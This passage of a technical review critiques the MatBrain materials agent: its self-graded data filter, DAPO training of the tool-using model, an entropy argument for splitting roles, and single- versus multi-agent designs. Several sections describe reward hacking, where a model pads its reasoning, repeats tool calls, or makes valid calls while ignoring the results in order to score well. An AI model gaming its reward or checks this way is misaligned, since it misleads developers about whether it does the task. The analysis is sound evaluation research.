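The final filter relied on DeepSeek-R1 to recognise errors in its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this kind of self-grading in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using tasks where software could determine the right verdict. When an answer failed a requirement, some models were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing answers as those of unrelated models, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed no clear bias. They did not test DeepSeek-R1.

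A panel of models from five developers reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The Shenzhen team used three models from different developers to sort passages into categories but only one to grade the answers, where a second model would probably have been more useful. The grader, DeepSeek-R1, was given the source passage, which should have helped it catch answers that contradicted the article. It would be less likely to catch an error if it had misread the passage the same way twice.

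*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes measuring self-preference directly, by comparing a model's scores for its own answers with trusted judgments of the same answers. The experts' spot checks could have provided those judgments. Shi and colleagues don't report how many entries the experts checked, how often they agreed with DeepSeek-R1's scores, or how many entries the filter removed.

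## Training the model that uses the tools

Mat-R1 learned from written answers, but Shi and colleagues trained Mat-T1 by letting it run the programs in Mat-MCP and scoring how it used them.

### The tools in Mat-MCP

Mat-MCP has three search tools. One searches the web through Microsoft's Bing, one searches the scientific literature through the open-source program SearXNG, and one searches the team's own collection of documents. The scientific programs fall into five groups.

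| Group | Programs | What Mat-T1 can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Materials Project, OQMD | Look up known structures and properties |
| Structure generation | CrystaLLM, MatterGen | Propose new crystals |
| Structure checking | Pymatgen, a phase-diagram tool | Check distances between atoms, the plausibility of a formula, and stability |
| Property prediction | M3GNet, MEGNet, CHGNet | Relax structures, estimate band gaps, run molecular dynamics |
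| Simulation | MatterSim, FairChem, VASP | Predict properties, relax structures, run DFT |

With one call to the phase-diagram tool, Mat-T1 can estimate a compound's energy with CHGNet, fetch the competing compounds from the Materials Project and build the convex hull with Pymatgen.

Each tool runs in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs so that programs with conflicting requirements can share a computer system. Kubernetes manages the containers and starts more copies of a tool when demand rises. Demand is high during training because many attempts call the tools at once.

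To use a tool, Mat-T1 first writes out its reasoning and then a call in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. An invented call might look like this:

```
{"name": "relax_structure",
 "arguments": {"cif": "data_CsCl ...",
               "model": "CHGNet",
               "max_steps": 200}}
```

Software then checks that Mat-MCP contains a tool of that name and uses Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, to confirm that the call includes every required input in the right form. If an input is a CIF, Pymatgen must be able to read it. In the finished system, only calls that pass go to the Mat-MCP server, which runs the program. The software collects the output and any error messages, puts them in a standard format and returns them for the next step.

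These checks don't catch a readable CIF that describes an impossible crystal, such as the altered caesium chloride file. Mat-MCP can check the distances between atoms, but only if Mat-T1 requests it.

### Twenty thousand questions without answers

The training set, Mat-20K-RL, contains 20,000 difficult questions about generating structures, predicting properties and planning syntheses. Shi and colleagues selected them from the material they had prepared for Mat-R1 and left out the answers. They intended the questions to require several tools. For example, Mat-T1 might generate a structure with CrystaLLM, relax it with one of the fast potentials and then test its stability with molecular dynamics.

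The team started from Qwen3-14B, and the preprint's main text mentions no supervised training before the reinforcement learning. Other research gives conflicting evidence on whether to skip that step. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained small models to use general-purpose tools. Their seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, when they started with reinforcement learning, but only 39% when they first fine-tuned it on 400 examples.

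In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for chemistry tools. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 57% of their test questions correctly after reinforcement learning alone, 65.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 68% after both. Mat-T1 might therefore have benefited from training on some worked examples first, though it is larger and had different tools.

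### How DAPO works

The training algorithm was DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization), which researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong developed for mathematics. According to *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 50% on problems from a difficult 2024 contest, compared with 30% when trained with the simpler algorithm that DAPO builds on.

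For each question, Mat-T1 made eight separate attempts, each of which could include several tool calls. A program gave attempt i a reward Rᵢ and compared it with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the eight rewards are spread, and Aᵢ is called the advantage. If four attempts score 0.90 and four score 0.70, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the better attempts have an advantage of +1 and the worse ones −1. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well each attempt should go. Comparing attempts within a group makes that network unnecessary.

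Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.81 and 0.79 would produce the same advantages of +1 and −1. Even a minor part of the reward can therefore steer training when the attempts are otherwise equally good.

DAPO then adjusts the model's parameters to increase this quantity:

J = (1 / Σᵢ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ min(rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28)Aᵢ)

The sums run over every token t in every attempt i, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i. The ratio rᵢₜ is the token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The "clip" function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.28 with 1.28. Making a token in a good attempt more likely therefore increases J only until its probability has risen by 28%, and making a token in a bad attempt less likely increases J only until its probability has fallen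 by 20%. These limits keep one batch of attempts from changing the model too much.

Earlier algorithms usually set both limits at 20%. DAPO's developers point out that the upper limit restrains rare choices much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while the limit for a token at 90% is 108%, which it can never reach. As a result, the model tends to stick to its existing habits and stop trying alternatives. Raising the upper limit to 28% lets the rare token reach 1.28%, a small change that can build up over many updates. For Mat-T1, a rare choice might be a tool it seldom uses.

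Shi and colleagues also followed DAPO in removing the KL term, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model that many reinforcement-learning systems subtract from the quantity they maximise. DAPO's developers dropped it because a model learning to reason at length may need to change a great deal. This was fairly safe because their reward depended mainly on whether a mathematical answer was correct. With a less reliable reward, a model can more easily raise its score by drifting towards behaviour that isn't useful.

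DAPO's "dynamic sampling" discards a question if the model's attempts at it are all right or all wrong, since the model learns nothing from identical rewards. This step produced the largest single improvement in the developers' tests, from 42% to 50%. It probably helped Mat-T1 much less, because part of Mat-T1's reward varies continuously with the length of its reasoning, so eight attempts would almost never earn the same reward. The preprint doesn't explain how the team adapted the rule.

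Mat-T1 went through the 20,000 questions once, which makes about 160,000 attempts, on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs.

### The reward

Without reference answers, the reward has to come from the attempt itself. Shi and colleagues combined four scores, each between 0 and 1:

R = 0.1 R_turns + 0.3 R_think + 0.25 R_format + 0.35 R_syntax

R_turns is meant to discourage Mat-T1 from answering too soon. It is 0 if Mat-T1 uses no tools, 0.5 if it uses them in one turn, 0.7 in two turns and 1 in four or more. The published formula gives no value for three turns.

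R_think increases with the average length of the model's written reasoning, L̄, in tokens per step:

R_think = tanh(L̄ / 500)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. An average of 100 tokens gives 0.20, 500 gives 0.76 and 1,000 gives 0.96.

R_format checks the order of the text. Of the K intermediate steps, let k be the number in which reasoning comes before the tool call. Let f be 1 if reasoning also comes before the final answer, and 0 otherwise. Then

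R_format = 0.4 (k / K) + 0.6 f

R_syntax is the fraction of the attempt's M tool calls that are valid:

R_syntax = (number of valid calls) / M

A call is valid if it passes the two checks described above, on the tool's name and on its inputs.

Consider an attempt with two valid calls on separate turns, 500 tokens of reasoning per step and perfect format. Its reward is

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 ≈ 0.90

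Suppose the question asked for the energy above hull of an invented compound, A₂X, and the correct value was 50 meV per atom. An attempt that answered 50 would score 0.90, and so would one that answered 500, because no part of the reward measures whether the answer is correct. The table compares other invented attempts, all with perfect format.

| Attempt | Reasoning per step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
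| Two valid calls | 500 tokens | 0.90 |
| Two valid calls | 100 tokens | 0.73 |
| One invalid call, then a corrected version | 500 tokens | 0.72 |
| One database lookup | 1,000 tokens | 0.94 |
| The same database lookup on four turns | 1,000 tokens | 0.99 |

Reasoning length matters much more than the number of turns. Going from 100 to 500 tokens per step adds 0.17, while going from one turn to four adds only 0.05. An invalid call carries a large penalty, which encourages careful syntax but may also steer Mat-T1 away from tools with complicated inputs.

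### Why the team left out correctness

Shi and colleagues argue that materials problems have many valid solutions, so judging only the final result can give the model too little guidance or mislead it. They also argue that scientific software can itself serve as a check. A program accepts only certain inputs, so a call that runs must respect at least some physical constraints.

A researcher could reasonably look up a band gap in the Materials Project, estimate it with MEGNet or calculate it with VASP. This variety is a good reason not to compare Mat-T1's calls with a single reference sequence, but not a reason to ignore the answer, which can be checked whichever route the model takes. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives this as an advantage of rewarding an agent only for completing its task, since the agent can use any sequence of calls and gains nothing from correct syntax alone.

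The argument is stronger for questions with no single right answer, such as how to make a compound. But Mat-20K-RL also includes property predictions, and the team's own tests score such predictions against the Materials Project. The reward could have included correctness only for those questions.

Rewarding the model for reporting the tools' results in its final answer would have required some care. When Dariani and colleagues added such a reward, training became less stable. The program that checked for this accepted only exact matches. Their model reported 92% of numerical results to within 1%, but only 57% exactly, so the program often marked good answers as failures. Allowing a small margin of error should avoid much of this problem.

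The argument about physical constraints is partly right. Mat-T1 can't earn a syntax reward with a malformed crystal file or a tool that doesn't exist, but the constraint is fairly loose. In the team's later catalyst search, MatterGen ran successfully but produced many structures that further checks rejected, some because their atoms overlapped. The formula also seems to score a call before the program runs, so a VASP call that passed the checks would still count as valid if the calculation then failed to converge.

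Shi and colleagues say that their approach also reduces reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. They reason that Mat-T1 has to run tools instead of memorising answers. The model indeed can't memorise answers that the training set doesn't contain. They also say that it can't maximise its reward with one trivial database lookup. This is correct, but the safeguard is weak, because a single lookup with 1,000 tokens of reasoning scores 0.94.

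### Evidence from similar rewards

Shi and colleagues cite *ToolRL* in support of using tools to check a model's work, but its results give reason for caution about R_think. In *ToolRL*, Qian and colleagues added a reward that grew with the length of the reasoning up to 512 tokens, close to Mat-T1's scale of 500. The table shows the effect on the Berkeley test.

| Model | Without length reward | With length reward |
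|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 44.1% | 45.0% |

With the length reward, the smallest model did especially badly on questions that none of the available tools suited, recognising under 5% of them, compared with 56% without the reward. Raising the target length gradually during training didn't help. The larger Qwen model was harmed less, so such a reward may also do less harm to a 14-billion-parameter model. But length counts for much more in Mat-T1's reward, where it accounts for 30% of the range, compared with about an eighth in *ToolRL*.

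Qian and colleagues based most of their reward on whether the model chose the right tool and inputs, by comparing its calls with reference calls. When they gave correct format as much weight as correct calls, the smallest model's score fell from 46% to 39%. Their results do support one feature of R_syntax, partial credit, because the same model's score fell to 37% when they rewarded a set of calls only if all of it was right.

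Rewarding a model for using more tools can also lead it to make needless calls. Dariani and colleagues rewarded a model for making all the calls in a reference solution, with no penalty for extra ones. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.3. About half of its calls were repeats, and 97% of attempts reached the call limit without giving an answer. Penalising extra calls brought the average down to about three.

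Mat-T1 is unlikely to go that far, because R_turns stops rising at four turns and the format score requires a final answer. Pointless repetition within those limits is more plausible. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that a programming agent can rerun the same test several times to appear to be fixing and retrying its work. In that project, a program deducts points for repeated or empty commands but never awards points for avoiding them. Mat-T1's reward has no such deduction.

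There is still a good case for giving some reward for tool use. In *OpenReward* (2025), a model rewarded only for the final result searched too little, the kind of premature answering that Shi and colleagues wanted to prevent. When it was also rewarded for tool use regardless of the result, it searched too much. The developers therefore gave the tool-use reward only when the final judgment was correct. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a looser version, in which the reward for making calls is always smaller than the reward for success. *ToolVision* (2026) proposes testing in advance which questions a model answers better with tools, and rewarding tool use only on those. All three approaches need some way to tell whether an answer is right.

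An agent can make valid tool calls and still reach poorly supported conclusions. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe "tool-call hacking", in which an agent makes proper calls but doesn't use the results. One sign is that its reasoning stays the same when researchers change what the tool returned. Another is that it relies on one or two tools whatever the question. The researchers found that these problems could arise even when the reward included the correctness of the final answer.

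Ma and colleagues consider search tools more vulnerable to this problem than calculation programs, because a wrong calculation usually shows up as an error or a wrong answer. Mat-MCP has both kinds of tool, so its simulation programs should be less prone to the problem than its search tools. However, a wrong number can discourage bad behaviour during training only if the reward takes it into account.

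The most relevant comparison is probably another result from Dariani and colleagues, whose main reward also ignored the final answer. They trained a Llama model with this reward after supervised fine-tuning. Its tool-choice score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary calls, rose slightly from 94.8% to 95.9%, but its share of correct final answers fell from 69.5% to 64%. Two Qwen models improved on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Unlike Mat-T1, these models also had reference calls to learn from.

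MatBrain's division of labour reduces this risk, since Mat-R1 writes the final answer and Mat-T1 mainly has to supply it with useful results. But the reward doesn't measure usefulness either, so Mat-T1 gets the same reward for looking up the wrong compound as for looking up the right one.

Running real tools during training is a clear strength of the design. In the chemistry experiments, a model wrote "compound CID" where the tool expected "compound\_CID", received an error message and corrected the name in its next call. Dariani and colleagues note that it couldn't have learned this from their worked examples, which contained only successful calls. Mat-T1 could also learn from real errors, although its reward still penalized failed calls.

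### What changed during training

Mat-T1 learned the required format within about 200 training steps. The scores for turns, reasoning length and syntax rose more slowly before levelling off, and the average reward reached about 0.95. Mat-T1's token entropy also rose, meaning its choices of the next token became less predictable.

An average of 0.95 implies fairly long reasoning. Even with perfect scores on the other three parts, R_think would have to contribute 0.25, which takes about 600 tokens per step. Shi and colleagues interpret the growing length as deeper thinking, and the rising scores as a move from basic tool use to a diverse selection of tools. But the reward directly encouraged length, so the model could have written more without reasoning better. None of the four scores measures diversity, so four identical calls score the same as four different ones.

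The curves show that Mat-T1 became very good at earning this reward, but they are much weaker evidence that it became good at materials research. DAPO's developers found that the final training reward often correlated little with accuracy on new problems, even though their reward was based on correct answers. The MatBrain team's accuracy tests are more informative. In those tests, other language models did better with Mat-T1 than with ReAct.

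The reported lengths are also hard to reconcile. Shi and colleagues say that their training setup handled contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, but that the average total length of input and output rose from about 12,000 to 19,000. Since an average can't exceed a true maximum, the 16,000-token limit may have applied only to the text generated after the question, or the average may have counted some text more than once as it passed from turn to turn. If the software instead cut off long attempts, many would have lost their final answers and the 0.15 of the reward that depended on them, which would be hard to explain given an average reward of 0.95.

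## How the two models work together, and why they were separated

During training, Mat-T1 worked alone and wrote its own final answers. In the finished system, it passes its results to Mat-R1, which either answers the user or sends Mat-T1 back to get more results.

### The control loop

Shi and colleagues built the loop with LangGraph, a framework in which developers describe an agent as a set of steps and the routes between them. The two models communicate through a shared record, which holds the context of the task and every tool result so far. Each round has five steps:

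1. Mat-T1 reads the user's question or, in later rounds, Mat-R1's latest instruction. It plans what to do and writes the tool calls.
2. Software checks the calls as it did in training, and sends only the valid ones to Mat-MCP.
3. Software adds the tools' output and any error messages to the shared record.
4. Mat-R1 reads the whole record and judges whether the results are physically plausible. It writes an interpretation and a decision about what should happen next.
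5. Software reads the decision. If Mat-R1 wants more evidence, its instruction goes to Mat-T1 and a new round begins. Otherwise the loop ends and the user gets Mat-R1's answer.

Mat-R1 might ask for more evidence because a structure relaxation didn't converge, for example, or because the record contains no band structure.

A default limit of six rounds keeps the two models from looping forever, so Mat-R1 can send Mat-T1 back at most five times. After that, the software makes Mat-R1 give its best estimate from whatever the record contains. The preprint's main text doesn't state whether users can tell a forced estimate from an answer that Mat-R1 judged well supported.

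One advantage of this design is that Mat-T1 chooses the tool and writes the inputs, so Mat-R1 isn't continuing its own earlier reasoning when it judges the result. But Mat-R1 can judge only what is in the record. If Mat-T1 looks up the wrong compound, Mat-R1 can detect the error only if the record names the compound.

The two models don't seem to have been trained to work together. Mat-R1 was trained on questions with written answers, and the main text mentions no training examples in which it reads a series of tool results and writes the next instruction. It presumably does this using abilities that Qwen3 already had.

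### The stability of Li₂ZrCl₆

Li₂ZrCl₆ is an electrolyte, a material that carries ions between the two ends of a battery. Shi and colleagues used MatBrain to assess its stability. The table lists the steps of the loop for this case and marks which ones the preprint's main text documents.

| Step | In this case | Documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Mat-T1 writes a call | It calls the phase-diagram tool | Yes, but without the wording of the call |
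| Software checks the call | It confirms the tool's name and inputs | Only as a general rule |
| The tool runs | CHGNet estimates energies, the Materials Project supplies data on known compounds, and Pymatgen builds the hull for lithium, zirconium and chlorine | Yes |
| The result enters the record | Li₂ZrCl₆ lies 0.028 eV per atom above the hull | The value, yes |
| Mat-R1 interprets it | The compound is metastable: it should last at room temperature but could decompose if the temperature isn't carefully controlled | Yes, though credited to MatBrain as a whole |
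| Mat-R1 ends the task or asks for more | Unknown | No, and neither is the number of rounds |

The compound lies 28 meV per atom above the competing mixture, or about 0.25 eV per nine-atom formula unit. That is well within the 100 meV per atom that MatterGen's developers allowed for a "stable" material. The exact value is less certain, because CHGNet's average error on unfamiliar materials is about 30 meV per atom. If the tool compares CHGNet's estimate for Li₂ZrCl₆ with stored DFT energies for the competing compounds, the full error carries into the result, and the compound could be on the hull or twice as far above it. If CHGNet calculates all the energies, some of the error should cancel.

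The claim that the compound lasts at room temperature needs other evidence, because energy above hull shows whether decomposition would release energy, but not how fast it would happen. Mat-R1 must therefore have drawn on what it had learned about similar materials, or on a tool result that the main text doesn't mention. It could have used the loop to request more evidence, for example a molecular-dynamics simulation to test whether the structure survives at least a short time at room temperature.

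### The other case studies

Two of the other five case studies concern a perovskite with the formula CsPb(Cl₀.₂Br₀.₄I₀.₄)₃. Chlorine, bromine and iodine share the same positions in this crystal at random, so no single small unit cell describes it exactly. A CIF can instead give each position a fractional occupancy: 20% chlorine, 40% bromine and 40% iodine. Shi and colleagues report that conventional structure generators couldn't handle this, but MatBrain could. It then adjusted the lattice with Vegard's law, a rule of thumb that the size of a mixed crystal's cell is the weighted average of the sizes for the pure compounds:

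a ≈ 0.2 a(Cl) + 0.4 a(Br) + 0.4 a(I)

If the pure compounds have cube edges of about 5.6, 5.9 and 6.3 ångströms, the mixed crystal's edge would be 6.0 ångströms. The resulting file describes an average, so it doesn't show whether the three elements would stay mixed in a real sample or separate into regions of different composition.

MatBrain also wrote a procedure for making this perovskite at room temperature, including the starting materials and reaction conditions. The main text doesn't report anyone trying it.

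The remaining three cases concern Cs₂ErAgBr₆, another perovskite. MatBrain searched the databases, found no record of it and generated a structure. It then used MEGNet to estimate a band gap of 1.37 eV, which would suit a material that absorbs visible light, and simulated the crystal's X-ray diffraction pattern. Chemists can compare such a pattern with a measured one to check whether they have made the intended crystal. If the generated structure is wrong, the band gap and the pattern will be wrong too.

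The six cases show a wide range of uses, including one that standard generators fail at. Shi and colleagues say the cases confirm that MatBrain is a comprehensive research agent, but the developers chose the cases and report only one result for each, so the cases don't show how often MatBrain succeeds.

### What token entropy measures

The team's main scientific argument for using two models concerns token entropy, which measures how spread out a model's probabilities are over the next token:

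H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token, and the entropy is in bits. If ten tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1 and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If one token has a probability of 1, the entropy is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 3.32 bits equal 2.30 nats. Researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens in a piece of text.

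The team thinks one small model can't do both jobs well because analysis needs low entropy and planning tool calls needs high entropy. Diao (2026) adds in the *China Science Daily* article *首个材料领域轻量化、双模型协作的智能体发布* that a model judging a structure must follow the rules of chemistry and symmetry rather than improvise.

The preprint calls the resulting loss of flexibility or invented facts "entropy collapse". The argument is only about small models. Shi Tongyu, the preprint's first author, told Xinhua that much larger general models can also improve research ability, though at enormous cost.

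Entropy collapse has a narrower meaning in other research. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines it as a large fall in entropy during reinforcement learning that leaves the model considering only a few tokens at each step. Models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. This supports the concern about confident errors. However, the paper attributes the collapse to the training method, chiefly the way it reinforces tokens from successful attempts, and not to a conflict between two jobs. DAPO's developers, whom Shi and colleagues cite on entropy collapse, saw it in a model that only solved mathematics problems, and they reduced it by raising the upper clipping limit.

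### The team's measurements

Shi and colleagues measured entropy before and after training. The text doesn't state a unit for these averages.

| Model and task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis model, answering directly | 0.673 | 0.483 |
| Tool-using model, calling Mat-MCP | 0.878 | 0.974 |

They then gave Mat-R1 the results that Mat-T1 had collected. Mat-R1's average entropy rose slightly over the whole response, from 0.483 to 0.533, but fell from 0.12 to 0.05 in the section with the final answer. They believe Mat-T1's broad exploration allowed Mat-R1 to reach a more precise conclusion.

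These averages appear to come from a single question. For a broader comparison, the team sampled 200 questions from the test set and plotted how often each level of entropy occurred in Mat-R1, Mat-T1 and the two Qwen3 models they came from. Mat-T1's curve had a separate peak near 3.3 bits, while Mat-R1's fell steadily.

In the measurements, Mat-T1's choices were less predictable than Mat-R1's, and training widened the difference. This is weak evidence that the two jobs need separate models, because Mat-T1 and Mat-R1 also differed in starting model, task and training method.

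The training methods alone could explain much of the change. Fine-tuning on one teacher's answers tends to make a model's wording more predictable, whatever the subject. Mat-T1's reward favoured long reasoning regardless of whether the answer was correct, which leaves plenty of room for varied wording. Shi and colleagues attribute the rise in its entropy to the lack of a penalty for drifting from the starting model. But *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that such a penalty preserves entropy. If so, removing it would not by itself explain a rise.

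The peak near 3.3 bits also has more than one possible explanation. Shi and colleagues link it to the number of tools that Mat-T1 effectively chooses from, since 3.3 bits correspond to about ten equally likely options. But token entropy measures uncertainty about the next piece of text, so a sentence that could begin with any of ten equally likely words would have the same entropy as an even choice among ten tools. Measuring entropy only where Mat-T1 writes a tool's name would distinguish these explanations. Shi and colleagues also report that the peak is missing from Mat-R1 and the model it came from, but not whether Qwen3-14B has it. If Qwen3-14B already had the peak, training didn't create it.

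The most serious problem is that a model's entropy changes from token to token, depending on the text so far. Mat-R1 itself averaged 0.533 over its whole response but only 0.05 in the final answer. A single model can therefore spread probability over many tokens in one part of a response and put nearly all of it on one token in another.

### Low entropy and correct answers

The fall from 0.12 to 0.05 shows that Mat-R1 became more certain. This is because once the record contains an energy of 0.028 eV per atom, Mat-R1 can copy the number into its answer. If the tool had returned 0.28 instead, Mat-R1 could have copied that with the same certainty.

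*AlphaDiana* (2026) gives an example of confident errors. In tests of the language model Gemma 4 on the MMMU-Pro benchmark, many wrong attempts were long and had low entropy, both when the model answered directly and when it used the agent program OpenCode. With another agent program, ZeroClaw, wrong attempts had higher entropy than correct ones. The meaning of a given level of entropy therefore depends partly on the software around the model.

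There is better evidence that a fall in entropy after a tool call is a good sign. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models to use tools and had another language model grade each call as good or poor. They compared average entropy in the reasoning before and after each call. Entropy fell by about 0.025 in both models after good calls, but after poor calls it rose by 0.019 in one model and 0.011 in the other.

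They then rewarded a model for calls that lowered its entropy. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way averaged 42.4% on five tests of mathematics and question answering, compared with 38.9% after standard reinforcement learning. The reward also depended on how correct the final answer was, so the model couldn't earn it just by becoming more certain.

These results make the drop in Mat-R1's answer section more encouraging, since useful tool results would produce such a drop. But Li, Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in single models that wrote both the reasoning and the tool calls, so the drop isn't evidence that using two models helps.

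### Does tool use need high entropy?

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) partly supports the claim about tool planning. In its experiments, keeping entropy fairly high during training helped models learn to use tools, especially weaker models. Training on a more varied set of problems kept entropy higher, and a model reached 50% on a difficult mathematics contest in 150 training steps, compared with 220 when it trained only on mathematics problems. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit also helped, which supports one of Shi and colleagues' choices for Mat-T1.

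But exploration during training is different from uncertainty in use. A model may need to try many tools while it learns which ones work, and then choose confidently. Yu, Yang and colleagues got the best results from models that made fewer, more deliberate calls. Their final model used a single network for both reasoning and tool use. It had only four billion parameters, less than a third as many as Mat-T1, and they report that it outperformed 32-billion-parameter models on this kind of task. Its tests covered mathematics, science and programming, which need far fewer kinds of tool than materials research does. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that small models in general can't do both jobs.

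Several newer training methods treat high entropy as useful at certain points. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), which Shi and colleagues cite for their claim, measures how entropy changes after each tool result and uses this to decide where the model should try additional continuations. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) encourages exploration just after successful tool calls, where it reports that uncertainty is highest. This finding is compatible with the fall in entropy that Li, Wang and colleagues measured, because they averaged over the whole next piece of reasoning. A model could be unsure how to begin its response to a result and then quickly settle on an interpretation.

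Too much exploration also has drawbacks. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) limits extra attempts when several uncertain tool calls occur in a row, and reports better results than seven other training methods across 14 benchmarks. The evidence therefore favours controlling where a model explores over raising its average entropy, and developers can control where it explores without using a second model.

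### Training one model for both jobs

A stronger argument for separation is that the two jobs may interfere with each other during training. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports one form of this in a model that could either call a tool or answer directly. The model called a tool in about 27% of its attempts at the start of reinforcement learning, and the share stayed between 20% and 35%. Training did little to encourage more tool use, even on questions where tools would have helped.

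Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, tested interference directly. They trained models to answer questions with a search engine, then built versions in which only the reasoning tokens, only the tool-call tokens or both had affected the parameters. From 50 answers per question, they estimated each version's chance of success, s, and split it into separate effects. For the model trained on both kinds of token, the formula is

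ln(s / (1 − s)) = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₁₂ + λ₁₃ + λ₂₃

The first three terms are the effects of the original model, tool-use training and reasoning training. The others are the effects of combining them in pairs. λ₂₃ was negative for most questions, which means that learning tool use and reasoning in the same parameters gave a worse result than their separate effects would predict.

Reasoning and tool use seem to have been split between two models because they call for different changes to the parameters. Training calculates a direction in which to adjust the parameters, and the directions for reasoning tokens and tool-call tokens were nearly at right angles. An update that combines the two improves each skill less than a separate update would.

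The researchers then froze the original model and gave it two small sets of additional parameters, called adapters, one for reasoning and one for tool calls. The table compares this design with ordinary joint training by the average share of exactly correct answers on four question-answering tests.

| Starting model | Trained jointly | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 34.1% | 43.1% |
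| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 35.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 48.0% | 49.7% |

These results support the Shenzhen team's basic intuition, though the mechanism is conflicting updates, not conflicting levels of entropy. They also suggest that the benefit may be modest for MatBrain, since the gain was only 1.7 points for Qwen3-14B, a model of the same size and family as Mat-T1. The benefit may be larger for materials tools, whose inputs are more complicated than a search query.

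Separate adapters also worked about as well as separate models. On six tests of writing database queries, joint training averaged 71.6%, while two independent models and one model with two adapters both averaged 73.1%. The interference could therefore justify separate parameters for the two jobs, but not a second complete network.

The interference was concentrated in questions that a model could usually answer with either skill alone. On harder questions that needed both, Li, Yi and colleagues more often found that learning the skills together helped. This complicates the case for separation, because much of MatBrain's work needs both skills, since choosing a useful calculation depends on understanding the material.

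### One agent or several

Even well-trained specialists lose or misread some of the information they have to exchange. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four arrangements of several agents. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. The arrangement closest to MatBrain's was the central one, in which one agent directs the others and checks their work.

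The results depended heavily on the task. Central coordination raised the average score from 35% to 63% in financial analysis, where agents could investigate different questions at the same time. But it lowered the score from 57% to 28% in a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the last. It made almost no difference on office tasks with 16 tools, about as many as Mat-MCP has.

MatBrain's work includes both parallel and sequential tasks. Screening thousands of candidate crystals divides easily into independent jobs, but generating a structure, relaxing it and calculating its band gap must be done in that order. In the Minecraft task, much of the loss came from dividing a three-step job among several agents that repeated one another's work. MatBrain is probably less prone to this problem because only one of its models acts.

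Central checking helped contain mistakes. Based on records of the agents' work, coordination failures multiplied errors by an estimated 17 times when agents worked independently and four times when a central agent checked their work. The effect on finished tasks was much smaller, with multi-agent systems failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Mat-R1's review of each result is a similar safeguard if it can recognise bad results.

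Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. They used general models not trained for particular roles, so the threshold may not apply to MatBrain. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that, for work with users, a single agent should be the default unless there is evidence that several do better.

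### The missing comparison

To show how much accuracy, if any, the separation adds, the Shenzhen team would have to compare MatBrain with one model trained for both jobs. The preprint's main text reports no such model. The obvious candidate is Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned on the materials questions and then trained with the tools in Mat-MCP.

Two simpler tests would need no new training. Mat-T1 could answer the test questions alone, as it did during its own training, which would show what Mat-R1 contributes. Mat-R1 could call the tools itself through ReAct, which would show what Mat-T1 contributes to this particular pair. The main text doesn't report either result. Running the two original Qwen3 models in the same loop would also help separate the benefit of the loop from that of the training.

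In the team's tests, general models did better with Mat-T1 than with ReAct, which is good evidence for training a model to use these tools. The tests also show that a laboratory can keep Mat-T1 and replace the model that does the analysis, which is a practical benefit of separating the two. Neither result shows that one small model couldn't have learned both jobs. If a single 30-billion-parameter model did as well as the pair, a laboratory wouldn't need Mat-T1 or the roughly 28 gigabytes of memory it occupies.

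## The accuracy tests and the 66% figure

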